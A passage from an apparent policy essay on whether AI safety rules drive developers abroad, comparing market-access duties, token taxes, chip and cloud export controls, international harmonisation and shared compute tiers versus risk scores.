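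The rapid spread of abilities also weakens the case for a national ban. If rivals catch up within months, a country can slow its own developers slightly without losing much, but stopping them completely would prevent little. Abiri's argument therefore supports moderate duties better than it supports a ban that only one country adopts.

Other factors may affect where developers locate more than AI law does. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The economic model in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* suggests that companies choose where to build data centres mainly by how soon they can get electricity, and that energy prices and tax incentives matter less. A safety duty that costs a few million dollars is unlikely to outweigh a year's delay in getting power, but a licence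 that takes a year to obtain might.

### Rules that follow the customer

The most direct remedy is to regulate access to the market. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes this argument about taxes, proposing to charge for AI use at the point of sale so that the tax depends on where people use a model, not where the developer hosts it. By contrast, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) warns that a tax on data centres' electricity or water could lead companies to move their computing abroad in search of the lowest rate.

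The same reasoning applies to safety duties. If a developer makes a profit of $400 million a year in a market before paying $30 million for these duties, it would lose $370 million a year by leaving, so regulators shouldn't take a threat to leave very seriously. If it makes only $20 million there, the threat is believable. Large markets can therefore demand more than small ones. The EU gained stronger tools to enforce its demands in August 2026, when the Commission became able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

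Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, expects companies to adapt their core models to EU rules because they want to stay in such a large market. If they sell the same model everywhere, people outside the EU also benefit. But Apple had proposed a special EU version of Siri AI, which would have limited the change to Europe. A duty is more likely to benefit people elsewhere if it applies during training, because training a separate frontier model for one market is expensive, while a filter on the finished model is easy to switch off outside the EU.

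Market access gives a regulator much less influence over a banned model, because the developer can't earn anything in that market by improving its safeguards unless the law lets it get the ban lifted that way. Market rules also don't reach a person who downloads open weights and runs them at home. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the problems that still need research.

### Controls on chips and cloud services

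Controls on chips and cloud computing can cover training that market rules miss. A safety regulator could adapt the November 2026 approach by requiring data centres to refuse any training run above a compute threshold unless the developer shows a licence. The present rule restricts only companies from certain countries, however safe their models are, and does not stop anyone else from training dangerous ones.

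Such controls work only while a few countries control the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Business Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next generation of models mainly on Huawei chips. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives, which may make the controls less effective the longer they last.

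Governments also change their policies on chip exports. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips going to China with a case-by-case review. A safety rule that depends on chip controls could become much less effective when trade policy changes.

### Matched lines and pressure on other countries

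If two countries have the same rules, a developer can't escape them by moving from one to the other. New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law, which gives developers less reason to move within the United States. But getting most countries to adopt the same rules may not prevent most leakage. If four of five equally attractive countries adopt the same ban, developers can all move to the fifth.

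Few countries have enough chips, electricity and skilled staff for a frontier training run. An agreement among those countries could prevent most relocation even if a hundred others stayed out. As more countries build large data centres, the agreement would need more members.

Governments can also press others to match their controls. Malaysia began to require permits for movements of American AI chips in July 2025, while it faced a 25% US tariff. An analyst quoted in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* thought the ministry wanted to avoid becoming a target of export controls. The November 2026 rule continues this approach. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, BIS will consider how well a country enforces its own controls when it reviews licences, and the US government may restrict imports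 from countries that tolerate evasion.

A country may respond to pressure by passing a matching law but enforcing it less strictly. Malaysia's permits apply to chips that cross its border, so they did not stop ByteDance from renting chips that stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia also earns money from its data centres, so it has a reason to enforce only as much as Washington can observe.

### Whether countries can share tiers or scores more easily

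A few shared tiers are probably easier to agree on than a shared risk score. For a tier based on compute, governments have to settle what to count, where to set the threshold and which duties apply above it. For a score, they also have to agree on a list of dangers, how likely and how damaging each one is, and a baseline for measuring added harm. Because risk estimates vary so much, two governments could use the same formula and still give the same model very different duties. A developer would then look for the country whose assessors give its models the lowest risk scores.

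Tiers are also easier to verify than risk scores. A foreign inspector can compare a developer's compute figure with the number of chips, the electricity bill and the cloud provider's records, often without seeing the model. To check a risk score, the inspector would need details of the model's abilities and safeguards, which the developer and its government may want to keep secret. Tiers based on capability fall in between, because inspectors need access to the model but don't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

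The Diffusion Rule sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them, and one government chose the tiers for everyone else. A tier of models applies the same threshold to every member's developers, so the Diffusion Rule doesn't show that governments would reject it. Both American chip rules also measured computing power in the same unit, though the two administrations disagreed about almost everything else in the design.

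There is some hope that countries could agree on shared risk scores for AI models, because the Basel Committee persuaded many countries to accept banks' own risk estimates, although it later had to add the output floor.

Countries could combine tiers and risk scores by agreeing on a minimum tier and letting each member add duties based on its own scores. Suppose the shared duties cost a developer $20 million, one country's score adds $15 million, and moving costs $25 million. Moving to another member would save the developer at most $15 million, so it would stay. Without the shared minimum, it could save $35 million by moving to a country with no rules, so it would leave. Members could raise the minimum as their testers' estimates came closer together.
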